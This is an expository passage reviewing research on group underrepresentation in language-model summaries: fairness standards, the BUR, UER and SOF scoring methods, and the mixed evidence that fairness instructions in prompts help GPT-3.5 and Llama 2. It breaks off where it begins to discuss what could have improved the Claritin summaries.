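# Fairness instructions in prompts and the underrepresentation of groups in language model summaries

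## What it means for a summary to underrepresent a group

A fairness instruction is a sentence or short passage in a prompt that asks a language model to treat groups of people fairly when it summarises what they wrote. Some of these instructions also say what makes a summary fair. Researchers became interested in them because models often give a group a smaller share of the summary than it has of the source texts. Many readers see only the summary, so much of a group's audience never sees what the summary leaves out.

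Multi-document summarisation turns a set of texts on one subject, such as the reviews of a product or the news reports of an event, into a single short text. Large companies already publish such summaries. In April 2025, Apple described how it summarises user reviews in its App Store in 100 to 300 characters. One language model breaks every review into statements about a single topic, another names the topics so that similar statements can be grouped, and a third writes the paragraph from a selection of statements. The selection has to agree with the app's overall ratings, which is a loose rule for representing reviewers' opinions fairly.

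An extractive summary consists of sentences or posts that a program copies from the source. An abstractive summary is newly written text, which is what a language model normally produces on request. A group's share is easier to count in an extractive summary. If a program copies fifty tweets, anyone who knows who wrote them can count how many came from women. But when a model writes that users find a product "good", the word may come from a man's tweet, a woman's tweet or both, so nobody can count shares without first adopting a rule for tracing words to their source.

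Much of the vocabulary for abstractive summaries comes from *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The paper defines a social attribute as a property that sorts the source texts into groups. The attribute is the author's gender for tweets about the allergy drug Claritin, the party a tweet favours for tweets about an election, the number of stars for Amazon reviews, and the speaker's name for court transcripts. The definitions treat people who gave a chair two stars as a group in the same way as women, though only women are a social group in the ordinary sense.

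The paper's opening example uses four Amazon reviews of a chair. Two reviewers like it: one bought it cheaply to start a home shop, and the other, a caregiver, finds that it helps with grooming elderly people. Two dislike it. One complains of a stench that fills the room. The other says that the red chair is closer to neon orange, the footrest is unstable, the quality is poor, and returning it cost money. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, summarised the reviews in four sentences, two for each side. The first two recommend the chair for a home shop and praise its price and its usefulness to caregivers and the elderly. The last two mention "some complaints" about the smell and say that some reviewers question the quality. The summary omits the colour, the footrest and the cost of the return.

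Zhang and colleagues call this summary unfair because it takes more from the positive reviews and leaves out critical points. The imbalance in length is mild, with 28 words for the positive reviews and 20 for the critical ones. The critical reviews mostly lose detail. The summary reduces the second critic's list of defects to the word "quality", and a shopper couldn't tell from it that half of the reviewers were unhappy.

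### Two standards for a fair share

A summary underrepresents a group when the group's share of the summary is lower than it ought to be, so the definition depends on the choice of a target share. Let $p_x(v)$ be the share of group $v$ in the source, $p_y(v)$ its share in the summary and $p_g(v)$ its target share. The group is underrepresented when $p_y(v)$ is below $p_g(v)$, in practice by more than some tolerance. Ratio fairness sets the target equal to the source share, $p_g(v) = p_x(v)$. Equal fairness gives each of $r$ groups the same target, $p_g(v) = 1/r$, regardless of their shares in the source. Zhang and colleagues also let users choose any other target.

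Suppose the source is eight news articles of equal length about one event: six from left-leaning outlets, one from a centrist outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles in the source | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Target under ratio fairness | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Target under equal fairness | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

A summary that meets the ratio target gives the right-leaning article three-eighths of the space it would get under the equal target, while one that meets the equal target gives the left-leaning articles less than half of their proportional share. A summary halfway between the two, with roughly 54% for the left, 23% for the centre and 23% for the right, misses both targets. The left is 21 percentage points short of the ratio target, and the centre and the right are each about 10 points short of the equal target. The two targets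 require different shares, so a better model or prompt cannot meet both.

It disappears only when the groups are equally large in the source. Olabisi and Agrawal (2024), in *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*, could adopt equal representation without further argument because their source sets contain the same number of documents from every dialect group. News coverage is less balanced. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, assembled 742 articles on 181 events and required at least one article from the left, the centre and the right for each event, so events with three articles are balanced. Among events with six to nine articles, the number of left-leaning articles grows while the other two groups stay small, so the lopsided example above resembles a well-covered event in that collection.

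Zhang and colleagues used ratio fairness in their experiments because they held that a summary should compress the source while keeping its original distribution. Someone who reads only the summary then gets roughly the right idea of how opinion is divided. Equal fairness can badly mislead that reader, because a single complaint among a hundred reviews would take up half the summary.

Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2018), in *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, derive equal fairness from the principle that groups with equal standing in some relevant respect deserve equal treatment. If two groups write equally good texts, both have the same claim to be heard. This argument is most persuasive when the proportions in the source are accidental. For example, six out of eight articles may lean left only because of which outlets somebody happened to collect, and ratio fairness would present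 that imbalance to the reader as a fact about the event.

Equal fairness, though, depends awkwardly on how many groups the labels define. AllSides, whose media ratings Huang, Maab and Yamagishi used, sorts outlets into five categories, which the researchers merged into three because they had too few "lean left" and "lean right" articles. The centre should get a fifth of an equally fair summary if there are five groups and a third if there are three, even though the articles are the same. Under ratio fairness, its share is the same in both cases.

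Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Dash and colleagues rank one standard above the other, and both say so explicitly. Most of the tests still use ratio fairness, so one objection to it is important. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, point out that source texts repeat each other, and some may do so more than others. In their example, 67% of the reviews are positive and mostly discuss the same two topics, while the other 33% are negative and spread over four. A summary with proportional shares has to repeat one of the positive points. A single sentence beginning "most reviewers" could cover all the positive reviews, but a count of sentences would give it no more weight than a sentence about one person's complaint. Li and colleagues therefore propose measuring how likely a summary sentence is to cover a given source text, and requiring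 that this likelihood not depend on the text's group. The objection seems right for reviews, where people do repeat each other. It also means that a summary can miss its ratio target and still inform the reader well.

### Where the concern came from

The problem is older than chatbot summaries. *Fairness of Extractive Text Summarization* (Shandilya, Ghosh and Ghosh, 2018), a two-page conference paper, raised it for text and showed that many existing extractive programs produce unfair summaries. In 2019, Dash and colleagues, including all three of these researchers, presented a full argument and a larger test, using 4,037 tweets about Claritin, 2,120 about the 2016 US presidential election and 488 about the #MeToo movement.

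The researchers' case for fair representation depends on the groups writing tweets of similar quality but with different content. If one group's tweets were worse, a program could drop them on merit, and if all groups said the same things, it would hardly matter whose tweets it picked. To compare quality, the researchers counted the informative words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) in tweets about Claritin and found an average of 8.19 in men's tweets and 8.61 in women's. They also measured how much of each tweet's wording recurred in summaries made by human annotators, and the groups were again close, at 0.22 for men and 0.20 for women. To compare content, they relied on the annotators, who reported that the groups mostly expressed very different opinions. Women criticised Claritin much more than men did, and an earlier analysis of the same tweets had found that women mentioned serious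 side effects, such as heart palpitations, which men did not.

Counting nouns is a crude test of whether a tweet belongs in a summary, so the first fact is only loosely established. The second matters more, because a summary of the Claritin tweets that underrepresented women could leave out side effects a patient would want to know about.

Dash and colleagues then had eight extractive programs pick 50 tweets from each set. They also applied a looser test than the two standards above, borrowed from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's rule for hiring, under which a group suffers "adverse impact" if its selection rate is below 80% of the rate of the most favoured group. On the Claritin tweets, a program called LexRank chose 34 of the 2,505 tweets by women and 16 of the 1,532 by men. The men's rate is 77% of the women's, so the summary fails. ClusterRank chose 33 and 17, which raises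 the men's rate to 84% of the women's, so its summary passes. Whether a summary is scored as fair or unfair can therefore depend on one tweet in fifty. Zhang and colleagues later kept an 80% tolerance in their scores for abstractive summaries.

Some gaps were much larger. Neutral tweets made up 7% of the election set, and one program included none. Women wrote 56% of the #MeToo tweets, and their share of the summary ranged from 40 to 68% depending on the program. Dash and colleagues observe that minorities were underrepresented in most cases, but the #MeToo results do not fit that pattern well, since six of the eight programs underrepresented women, who were the majority. The researchers attributed the gaps to the quantities the programs were built to optimise, none of which related to groups, and did not suspect intent.

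### Whether a fair share looks fair to a reader

All of this considers fairness from the perspective of the people who wrote the texts, but readers usually do not know who those writers were. In *Fairness for Whom*, Shandilya, Dash and colleagues (2021) therefore asked whether readers also see a summary as fair when each group has a fair share of it.

The researchers took 50 election tweets (17 pro-Democratic, 17 pro-Republican and 16 neutral) and 50 #MeToo tweets, half by men and half by women. From these they made 21 extractive summaries of 15 tweets each, varying the balance between groups in steps from one extreme to the other. One batch of election summaries, for instance, went from twelve pro-Democratic tweets and no pro-Republican ones to the reverse, with three neutral tweets in each. A second batch had five neutral tweets in each. Six annotators, three men and three women, first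 read the source tweets and listed every distinct opinion. They then rated each summary on a four-step scale from "very fair" to "very unfair" and gave their reasons. The researchers did not tell them the gender or politics of whoever wrote the tweets.

For the election, the fairness ratings followed the shares of the two camps. Most annotators called the lopsided summaries very unfair and those with similar numbers of tweets from both camps very fair. For #MeToo, the ratings bore no relation to the shares of men and women. The annotators' reasons suggest that they could tell which side a political tweet's author was on without labels. They apparently could not tell a man's #MeToo tweet from a woman's, and judged fairness by whether the summary covered the range of opinions.

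To test this explanation, Shandilya and colleagues had the annotators score how well each summary represented each opinion on their list. They then used the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality, to compute how unequally each summary represented the opinions. This inequality correlated strongly with the proportion of annotators who called a summary very unfair, with coefficients of 0.84 and 0.74 for the two election batches and 0.94 for #MeToo.

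The evidence is thin, with only six readers and two topics, and the same six people supplied both the fairness ratings and the opinion scores. The design also can't settle the choice between ratio and equal fairness. Both sources were split evenly, or as near as 50 tweets allow, so the two standards would lead to practically the same summary. One detail hints that balance between the two opposing camps mattered more to the annotators than the share of neutral tweets. The election summary with six tweets from each camp and three neutral ones counted as very fair, even though neutral tweets made up 32% of the source and only 20% of that summary.

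The people whose writing is summarised may judge a summary differently from the usual quality measures. Chhikara, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness for both Readers and Authors*, had 30 people write about each of three disputed topics, among them Brexit and compulsory Covid-19 vaccination, and then showed them seven extractive summaries of what they had written. On vaccination, the writers' favourite summary had the lowest score on ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with human-made summaries. Across all three topics, the usual quality measures correlated negatively with the writers' satisfaction. A developer who tunes a summariser on those measures alone would have no warning that the writers feel left out.

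### Three cheap remedies

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of getting fairer summaries from a model without retraining it. They wrote a definition of fairness into the prompt, asked for summaries of different lengths, and changed the temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words. *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) explains that retraining a model on balanced data becomes impractical as models grow, and that removing biased components requires direct access to the model, which rules out the proprietary systems that most of the public uses. Adding a sentence to a prompt requires no training and no access to the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training), and it costs almost nothing. However, *REFER* also notes that ordinary users rarely change a model's default settings and often have no accurate figures for how opinion in the source divides.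 Someone who wants a summary because there are too many reviews to read, for example, is unlikely to know how many of them are negative.

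## How underrepresentation is scored

Most tests of the three remedies use scores that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023. *REFER* and *Less Is More?*, both from 2025, still report the main ones. *Less Is More?* examines models with some of their weights removed. To compute the scores, a program splits the source by group, estimates how much of the summary comes from each group, and compares each group's share of the summary with its share of the source.

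Splitting the source is simple when the texts have labels. The program counts the words each group wrote and divides by the total. Because it counts words and not people, eight reviewers who write long reviews get a larger target than eight who write short ones.

### Tracing a summary back to the groups

The second step is the hard one, and Zhang and colleagues tried three methods. The simplest, N-gramScore, looks up each word of the summary in the source and credits it to every group that used it. Suppose the men's tweets consist of the two words "Claritin works" and the women's of the four words "Claritin makes me drowsy". The summary reads "Claritin works but makes some drowsy". "Works" is credited to the men, "makes" and "drowsy" to the women, and "Claritin" to both, while "but" and "some" match nothing. The men therefore get two of the five matches (40%) and the women get three (60%),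 compared with 33% and 67% of the words in the source.

Matching single words ignores how the summary uses them. A summary claiming that Claritin never makes anyone drowsy would give the women the same credit for "makes" and "drowsy". Matching phrases of two or three words would be stricter, but when the researchers tried it, more than 80% of the summaries had no phrase in common with the source.

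The other two methods use language models to compare meanings, so they can recognise a paraphrase. BERTScore turns words into vectors (lists of numbers that reflect a word's meaning in its context) and measures how close the summary's vectors are to those of the source. BARTScore relies on a model's estimate of how probable the summary is, given the source text. Either way, the program takes all the texts of one group together and gets a single number for how well the summary matches them. These numbers aren't shares, so a function called softmax converts them:

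$$p_y(v_i) = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{r} e^{s_j/T}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the matching score for group $v_i$, $r$ is the number of groups, and $T$ is a constant that the researchers set to 0.1. $T$ is also called a temperature, but it is unrelated to the temperature at which a model writes the summary. The value of $T$ strongly affects each group's share of the summary. If the scores for two groups are −3.00 and −3.05, a $T$ of 0.1 gives them 62% and 38%, while a $T$ of 1 gives them 51% and 49%.

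All of these methods tend to pull the shares towards equality. A word that both groups use adds one match to each, and softmax gives two groups half each when their scores are tied, whatever their sizes in the source. If women wrote 80% of the source, a tie would count as unfair to them. Zhang and colleagues found that models produced more unfair summaries of the Claritin tweets when the source was not evenly split between men and women. Some of that effect may come from the scoring rather than the models.

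### From shares to scores

The Binary Unfair Rate (BUR) is the percentage of summaries that fail a pass-or-fail test. A summary fails if, for at least one group $v_k$,

$$p_y(v_k) < \tau \cdot p_x(v_k)$$

where $\tau$ is the tolerance and $p_x$ and $p_y$ are again the shares of the source and the summary. Both *REFER* and *Less Is More?* describe BUR in words as the proportion of fair summaries, but the formula counts unfair ones, so lower is better.

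The Unfair Error Rate (UER) measures the size of the shortfall, averaged over the $r$ groups:

$$\text{UER} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r} \max\bigl(0,\; p_x(v_k) - p_y(v_k)\bigr)$$

Second-Order Fairness (SOF) measures how unevenly the shortfall is spread. If $s_k$ is the shortfall of group $v_k$, the term inside the sum above, and $\bar{s}$ is the average of these shortfalls, then

$$\text{SOF} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r} \lvert s_k - \bar{s} \rvert$$

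If a source is 60% female and 40% male, a tolerance of 0.8 requires men to make up at least 0.8 × 40% = 32% of the summary. A summary that is 70% female and 30% male therefore counts as unfair. Men are 10 points below their share of the source and women are 0 points below theirs, which averages to a UER of 5 points. A summary that is 67% female and 33% male would pass, with a UER of 3.5 points. A dataset's BUR can therefore change a lot while its UER changes little.

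Zhang and colleagues argue that the tolerance should depend on the use. They recommend 0.8 or more for political opinions, but think a much lower value may be enough for product reviews, where it may only matter that each group appears at all. They still used 0.8 throughout, including for reviews. To avoid depending on one value, they also propose a score called AUC (area under the curve), which averages BUR over all tolerances from 0 to 1. For a single summary, AUC is one minus the lowest ratio of any group's share of the summary to its share of the source. In the example, that is 1 − 30/40, or 0.25.

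### What SOF measures

For a single summary and two groups, SOF adds no information because it always equals UER. The shares sum to 100%, so only one group can fall short. If it is $d$ points short, the two shortfalls are $d$ and 0, their average is $d/2$, and each differs from that average by $d/2$. SOF and UER are therefore both $d/2$, which is 5 in the example above.

For GPT-3.5's summaries of the Claritin tweets, the published UER is 7.53 and the SOF is 0.17. These figures are compatible if Zhang and colleagues first averaged each group's shortfall over the whole dataset and then applied the SOF formula. A footnote in the first version of their paper supports this reading, since it implies average shortfalls of 7.70 points for one gender and 7.36 for the other. On this reading, SOF measures whether the summaries consistently underrepresent the same group. It can stay near zero even when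 individual summaries are badly unbalanced, as long as imbalances in opposite directions roughly cancel out.

The make-up of a dataset can also produce a low SOF. The researchers mixed the Claritin tweets in varying proportions of men and women. If mostly male and mostly female sources were about equally common, a model that always underrepresented the majority would underrepresent men in summaries of the mostly male sources and women in summaries of the mostly female ones, and the two shortfalls would cancel out. In *REFER*, Huang and colleagues averaged their results over balanced and skewed sets of sources, which may be why one of their tests of GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, gave an SOF of 6.52 alongside a UER of 7.86. Because SOF depends on the mix of sources, values from different papers are hard to compare.

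The same arithmetic casts doubt on one published SOF value, which bears on whether a fairness instruction makes a model favour one gender. For Claritin with the instruction, the published UER is 7.18 and the published SOF is 0.98. The first version of the paper also gives separate figures of 7.28% for men and 7.08% for women. These are presumably the two average shortfalls, since their average is exactly 7.18, but half the difference between them is 0.10. The published 0.98 may be a decimal slip, in which case SOF fell slightly with the instruction, from 0.17 to 0.10. Another slip seems likely in the Yelp results for Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta. Its UER under BERTScore is given as 0.03, although 30% of the summaries counted as unfair by the same method, and the other two methods gave UERs of 3.26 and 5.13.

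### PerspectiveSumm and the results of 2023

To apply the scores, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called PerspectiveSumm from six existing datasets. The table also shows the results for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, averaged over the three matching methods.

| Dataset | Source texts | Groups | Source sets | BUR (%) | UER (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claritin | Tweets about the drug | 2 genders | 1,350 | 66.37 | 9.94 |
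| US Election | Tweets from the 2016 campaign | 3 party leanings, one of them neutral | 1,350 | 79.93 | 6.99 |
| Yelp | Reviews of businesses | 3 sentiments | 1,500 | 39.42 | 3.72 |
| Amazon | Product reviews | 5 star ratings | 1,500 | 74.78 | 5.49 |
| Supreme Court | Oral arguments | 3 to 10 speakers | 665 | 96.79 | 4.57 |
| Intelligence Squared | Public debates | 2 to 10 speakers | 1,421 | 87.71 | 6.94 |

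The researchers drew the tweets at random in set proportions, put eight reviews in each Yelp and Amazon set, and cut the transcripts into segments short enough for the models. An automatic classifier labeled the sentiment of the Yelp reviews, so some of those labels are wrong. The researchers acknowledge that the proportions in their mixtures may not resemble those in real collections.

Zhang and colleagues tested nine models, all now well out of date: GPT-4, two versions of GPT-3.5, three sizes of Llama 2, Alpaca (an adaptation of the first Llama model), Google's PaLM 2 and Anthropic's Claude Instant. On the Amazon reviews, the eight models other than Claude Instant had BURs between 74 and 84%, with GPT-4 at about 75%. They take GPT-4's figure to mean that around three in four summaries have some bias towards one side or the other.

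BUR counts slight and severe underrepresentation the same, so a score can sound worse than it is. In one set of Amazon reviews of snack bags from the Zhang and colleagues repository, every reviewer gave five stars except one, who gave three and complained that the bags were too small for most purposes. That review makes up about 13% of the words. To pass at a tolerance of 0.8, a summary must give it nearly 11% of its own words, which is between five and six words in a summary of fifty. Leaving out one short clause is enough to fail. The omission might well matter to a shopper, but it is a much milder fault than omitting half of the customers' opinions.

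A summary has more chances to be scored unfair when there are more groups to represent. With word matching, 95% of GPT-4's summaries of Supreme Court arguments were unfair, but the AUC was only about 25%. By the arithmetic above, the most underrepresented speaker got roughly three-quarters of the proportional share on average, just below the threshold for a fair summary. Claude Instant could process whole transcripts, and 99 to 100% of its summaries were unfair, with a UER of only about 2 points.

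The number of groups distorts UER in the opposite direction, because the formula divides the total shortfall by that number. GPT-4's UER is lower for the Amazon reviews than for the Claritin tweets, but multiplying by the number of groups gives a larger total shortfall for the reviews, about 27 points compared with 20. Neither score is suitable for ranking datasets by fairness. Comparing two prompts on the same dataset avoids this problem.

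The researchers also scored about 100 human-written summaries from the Amazon and Yelp data. Human summaries did no better overall than those of GPT-3.5 (from here on, the version called GPT-3.5 Turbo), though the comparison depends on the matching method:

| | Human, Amazon | GPT-3.5, Amazon | Human, Yelp | GPT-3.5, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUR, word matching | 95.00 | 68.33 | 68.00 | 21.00 |
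| BUR, BERTScore | 95.00 | 76.67 | 53.04 | 36.00 |
| BUR, BARTScore | 91.67 | 93.33 | 56.00 | 64.00 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the human summaries are even less fair than the model's, but with BARTScore the human summaries score slightly better on both datasets. It is also odd that word matching and BERTScore gave the human Amazon summaries the same BUR and the same UER, 18.50, when they gave different results everywhere else in the comparison. With five groups, UER cannot exceed 20, so 18.50 would mean that almost the whole summary came from the wrong reviewers. The results show that a human-written summary is not a safe standard of fairness, but they are too uneven to show that people summarize less fairly than GPT-3.5 did.

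### How far to trust the scores

The choice of matching method can affect BUR more than the choice of model. For the same GPT-3.5 summaries of the Claritin tweets, BUR is 51.11% with word matching, 68.22% with BERTScore and 73.56% with BARTScore, a range of 22 points. When the researchers averaged the three methods, the eight models' scores on that dataset spanned only about 6 points. The method also changes the models' ranking. Llama 2 70B had the lowest BUR of the eight with word matching but the third highest with BARTScore. Zhang and colleagues used only word matching when they tested the effects of instructions, length and temperature, so a small improvement in those tests might not appear with another method.

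They checked the scores in two ways. One test used artificial summaries, replacing each summary in 100 Claritin examples with five tweets from its source. In one version all five tweets were by men, which should score as very unfair. The other version matched the source's proportions, so if men wrote 20% of the source's tweets, the summary had one tweet by a man and four by women. That should score as nearly fair, though not perfectly, because tweets differ in length. All three methods clearly separated the two versions. Word matching rated the all-male summaries as less unfair than the other two methods did, because many of the men's words also occur in the women's tweets.

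A score must pass this test to be useful, but passing proves little. The artificial summaries copy whole tweets, while a model's summary can contain words that nobody in the source wrote, which are harder to trace. The test also covers only the extremes, and most disputes about a prompt concern differences of a few points.

The check against human annotations is closer to real use. Four annotators worked on 50 examples (20 from Claritin, 20 from Yelp and 10 from the debates). They split each summary into the smallest separate statements and marked which group's texts supported each one. On GPT-3.5's Claritin summaries, the shares from BARTScore correlated with the annotators' shares at about 0.91. This correlation is high, but it is based on about 20 summaries from one dataset with two groups, and the researchers chose the softmax constant of 0.1 because it brought BARTScore closest to these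 same annotations. Tuning the constant on some summaries and measuring the correlation on others would have been a fairer test.

The annotators then rated how well each summary represented each group, on a scale from 1 to 5. These ratings were hardly independent of the counts, since the instructions allowed annotators to consult their own counts and reserved the top rating for groups with at least 80% of their source share. Even so, the two stages ranked the models differently on Claritin. By the statement counts, 82% of GPT-3.5's summaries were unfair, compared with 59% for text-davinci-003, an older version. By the ratings, the figures were 45% for GPT-3.5 and 52% for the older model. By BARTScore, they were about 74% for both. Agreement between the annotators' ratings was 0.41 (Randolph's kappa, where 1 is perfect), which the researchers call high. Li and colleagues call an almost identical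 0.42 in their own study moderate, which seems more accurate.

Huang and colleagues, in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, call balanced shares "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for fairness. They recommend automatic scores for screening large numbers of summaries and suggest that people may need to check those that look balanced but could be unfair in other ways.

A human evaluation by Li and colleagues raises doubts about the "necessary" part. They took 25 GPT-3.5 summaries of Amazon reviews for which BARTScore and their own coverage-based measure gave different results. Three annotators judged whether each summary was fair or leaned towards the positive or the negative reviews. Their judgments were closer to the coverage-based measure for 17 summaries and to BARTScore for 8. The researchers also drew 5,000 random resamples to test which sentiment the summaries overrepresented as a set.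 SOF matched the annotators in 5% of the resamples, compared with 95% for a coverage-based alternative.

The researchers told annotators that a fair summary should "pay equal attention to positive and negative reviews". This instruction probably influenced the result, because it is closer to equal fairness than to the ratio fairness that BARTScore was measuring here. All 5,000 resamples also come from the same 25 summaries, which the researchers picked because the two measures disagreed on them, so the resamples are weak evidence of how often SOF goes wrong on ordinary summaries.

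## Adding a fairness definition to the prompt

Zhang and colleagues describe their instruction as a definition of fairness. Their baseline prompt gives the model the tweets about Claritin, separated by double bars, and asks for "a short text containing the salient information". They added three sentences to this prompt. If men wrote two of every ten source tweets, the added sentences tell the model that males wrote 20% of the reviews and females 80%, and that the reviews are "mixed randomly in the source text". They then ask the model to make sure that "the male review" still makes up 20% of the summary's length.

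This instruction is a quota more than a definition. It sets a share for men, which also determines the share for women, but it doesn't use the word "fair" or explain what underrepresenting a group would mean. The percentage changes from one source to the next, so whoever writes the prompt has to know how many texts each group wrote. The researchers knew this because the dataset records the gender of each tweet's author.

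The quota also doesn't quite match the score, because it gives the men's share of the tweets, while BUR and UER compare shares of the words. The difference is small in one example from the paper, where men wrote two of the ten tweets and about 17% of the words. A harder problem is that the quota only makes sense if part of the summary belongs to men and the rest to women. A sentence such as "some people find it effective" may be based on tweets by both, so it has no male part for the model to lengthen or shorten.

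Zhang and colleagues published only the wording for gender. They also tested the instruction on the Yelp reviews and the election tweets, which have three groups each, so they must have used different wording for those.

### Results with GPT-3.5

The main test used GPT-3.5 at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next word. The researchers compared its summaries with and without the instruction, scoring them by word matching. The table shows each score without and then with the instruction, and also expresses BUR as a number of summaries.

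| Dataset | BUR (%) | Unfair summaries | UER (points) | SOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claritin | 51.11 → 47.48 | 690 → 641 of 1,350 | 7.53 → 7.18 | 0.17 → 0.98 |
| Yelp | 21.80 → 21.73 | 327 → 326 of 1,500 | 3.01 → 2.98 | 1.25 → 1.27 |
| US Election | 72.67 → 67.04 | 981 → 905 of 1,350 | 5.00 → 4.35 | 0.54 → 1.03 |

BUR and UER fell on all three datasets, but the difference on Yelp was a single summary. On the other two, the number of unfair summaries fell by 7 or 8%, but almost half of the Claritin summaries and two-thirds of the election summaries were still unfair.

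The changes in UER amount to about a word or less per summary. UER is an average over the groups, so the total shortfall in an election summary is three times the UER. That total fell from 15 points to about 13, a difference of about one word in a fifty-word summary. For Claritin, the total fell by 0.7 points, or about a third of a word. Many of the summaries that went from unfair to fair were therefore probably close to the pass mark already.

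Reported SOF rose on all three datasets, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a bias towards one gender. Only Claritin has gender groups, and its figure of 0.98 may be the decimal error described above, in which case its SOF fell. The change on Yelp is negligible.

For the election, SOF nearly doubled. SOF is the average distance of the three groups' shortfalls from their mean, so it puts bounds on the gap between the most and the least underrepresented group. That gap was between 1.2 and 1.6 points without the instruction and between 2.3 and 3.1 points with it. By the same calculation, the most underrepresented group's shortfall was between 5.4 and 5.8 points without the instruction and between 5.1 and 5.9 points with it. So although the average shortfall fell, the most underrepresented group, which the paper does not identify, may have gained nothing.

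### Could the gains be chance?

According to Zhang and colleagues, adding the definition can "significantly improve fairness", but they report no significance test. The published percentages are enough for a rough one. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the BURs without and with the instruction, and each comes from $n$ independent summaries, the standard error of their difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

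For Claritin, this gives a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. The drop of 3.6 points is about 1.9 standard errors, just under the 1.96 that researchers conventionally require for statistical significance. The evidence for the election drop is much stronger. It is 5.6 points with a standard error of 1.8, or about 3.2 standard errors. The Yelp difference is 0.04 standard errors, which is indistinguishable from zero.

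This calculation treats the two batches of summaries as unrelated, although they presumably come from the same source sets. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of two models whose exam scores differ by ten percentage points, a difference that is more significant if both models answered the same questions. Similarly, some sets of tweets are probably hard to summarise fairly with any prompt, and a paired comparison keeps this variation in difficulty from obscuring the difference between two prompts.

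The usual paired test for pass-or-fail results, McNemar's test, looks only at the source sets whose verdict changed. If $b$ sets went from unfair to fair and $c$ went the other way, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

and the same threshold of 1.96 applies. For Claritin, $b-c$ is 49, but the paper does not give $b+c$. If the two verdicts on a source set had nothing to do with each other, about 675 sets would have changed, and $z$ would again be 1.9. If fewer than 625 changed, $z$ would exceed 1.96. Two summaries of the same tweets by the same model are likely to have something in common, so the Claritin result would probably pass. The Yelp result could not, because with a net change of one summary $z$ is never above 1.

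*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that researchers publish paired differences, their standard errors and the correlation between the scores. Zhang and colleagues published none of these for the instruction test. Their code page lists only summaries from Alpaca and GPT-4, so an outsider can't download the GPT-3.5 summaries from there and count the changes.

The results also deserve less trust than the formulas suggest, because many source sets share tweets and so aren't independent evidence. The researchers drew the 1,350 Claritin source sets, which average 572 tokens (words or pieces of words), from only about 4,000 tweets, so each tweet must appear in several sets. The election collection is about half that size, and few of its tweets are neutral. If a prompt happened to work well on a few tweets, they would raise its score repeatedly, and the gain might not carry over to other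 tweets, let alone to another topic.

The test also had no control for the extra text. The researchers compared the instruction only with no instruction, not with three sentences of similar length unrelated to men and women, or with the same sentences containing a false percentage. Even a solid difference in BUR would not show whether the model had acted on the quota.

### The opposite result with Llama 2

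In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and the instruction did more harm than good.

| Dataset | BUR (%) | Unfair summaries | UER (points) | SOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claritin | 47.04 → 45.26 | 635 → 611 of 1,350 | 7.01 → 6.92 | 0.09 → 0.07 |
| Yelp | 21.80 → 23.13 | 327 → 347 of 1,500 | 3.02 → 3.25 | 1.53 → 1.78 |
| US Election | 60.07 → 68.44 | 811 → 924 of 1,350 | 3.89 → 4.36 | 0.94 → 0.28 |

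By the same rough calculation, the improvement on Claritin and the deterioration on Yelp are each about 0.9 standard errors, so either could easily be chance. The deterioration on the election tweets is about 4.6 standard errors. It is the largest change in either table, and it is on the dataset where GPT-3.5 improved most. Llama 2 was clearly the fairer of the two models on these tweets without the instruction, but the two were about level when it was added.

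Zhang and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on how well a model follows instructions. Some of the Llama 2 summaries they read repeated parts of the prompt or contained unnecessary remarks, such as a sentence beginning "The generated summary will be more fair".

Remarks like this could well raise BUR. Common words such as "the", "will" and "more" are likely to occur in every group's tweets, so they make the groups' shares more equal, and a camp that wrote most of the source is then underrepresented. The election scores fit this explanation. UER rose while SOF fell, as would happen if the padding lowered the share of whichever camp was largest, and the largest camp varied between source sets.

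However, the same padding should have worsened the Claritin scores, which instead improved slightly. The researchers also don't report how many summaries contained such remarks. Deleting the remarks and scoring the summaries again would have shown whether the instruction made the summaries themselves less fair or only added remarks around them.

Newer models are much less likely to recite their instructions, but the result still shows the risk of reusing a prompt on a different model without testing it. The instruction improved GPT-3.5's fairness score but made Llama 2's election summaries less fair by the same measure.

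### A proportion the model cannot see

The main objection to the instruction in the Claritin test applies to any model. The prompt specified that men should get 20% of the summary, but the researchers had shuffled the tweets and removed the labels, so nothing marked which ones came from men.

A person given the same prompt could not carry out the request. The setup is also odd, because anyone who can fill in an exact percentage will usually have a label for every text and could put it in front of that text. The paper reports no test of a prompt with those labels.

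The objection is weaker for the other two datasets, because a reader can often tell from a review whether the customer was satisfied, and from a tweet which candidate its author supports. If GPT-3.5 had been following the quota, the instruction should have helped most on those two. It did help most on the election tweets, but on Yelp, where the groups should be easy to recognise, it only reduced the number of unfair summaries from 327 to 326. It also helped on Claritin, where the groups are invisible. The Yelp figures may understate what a quota can do, because some of the automatic sentiment labels are wrong. There was also less room for improvement on Yelp, though 327 unfair summaries still left some.

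A later result is more encouraging for quotas on groups visible in the text. Huang and colleagues told newer models how many texts were on each side, such as how many reviews were positive and how many negative, and asked for a balanced summary reflecting that distribution. Of all their prompts, this one produced the fairest summaries on the two scores they compared. The two sets of texts were product reviews and political tweets, so the models could at least try to infer each text's side.

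What could have improved the Claritin summaries, then? No published experiment answers this, and what follows is inference.

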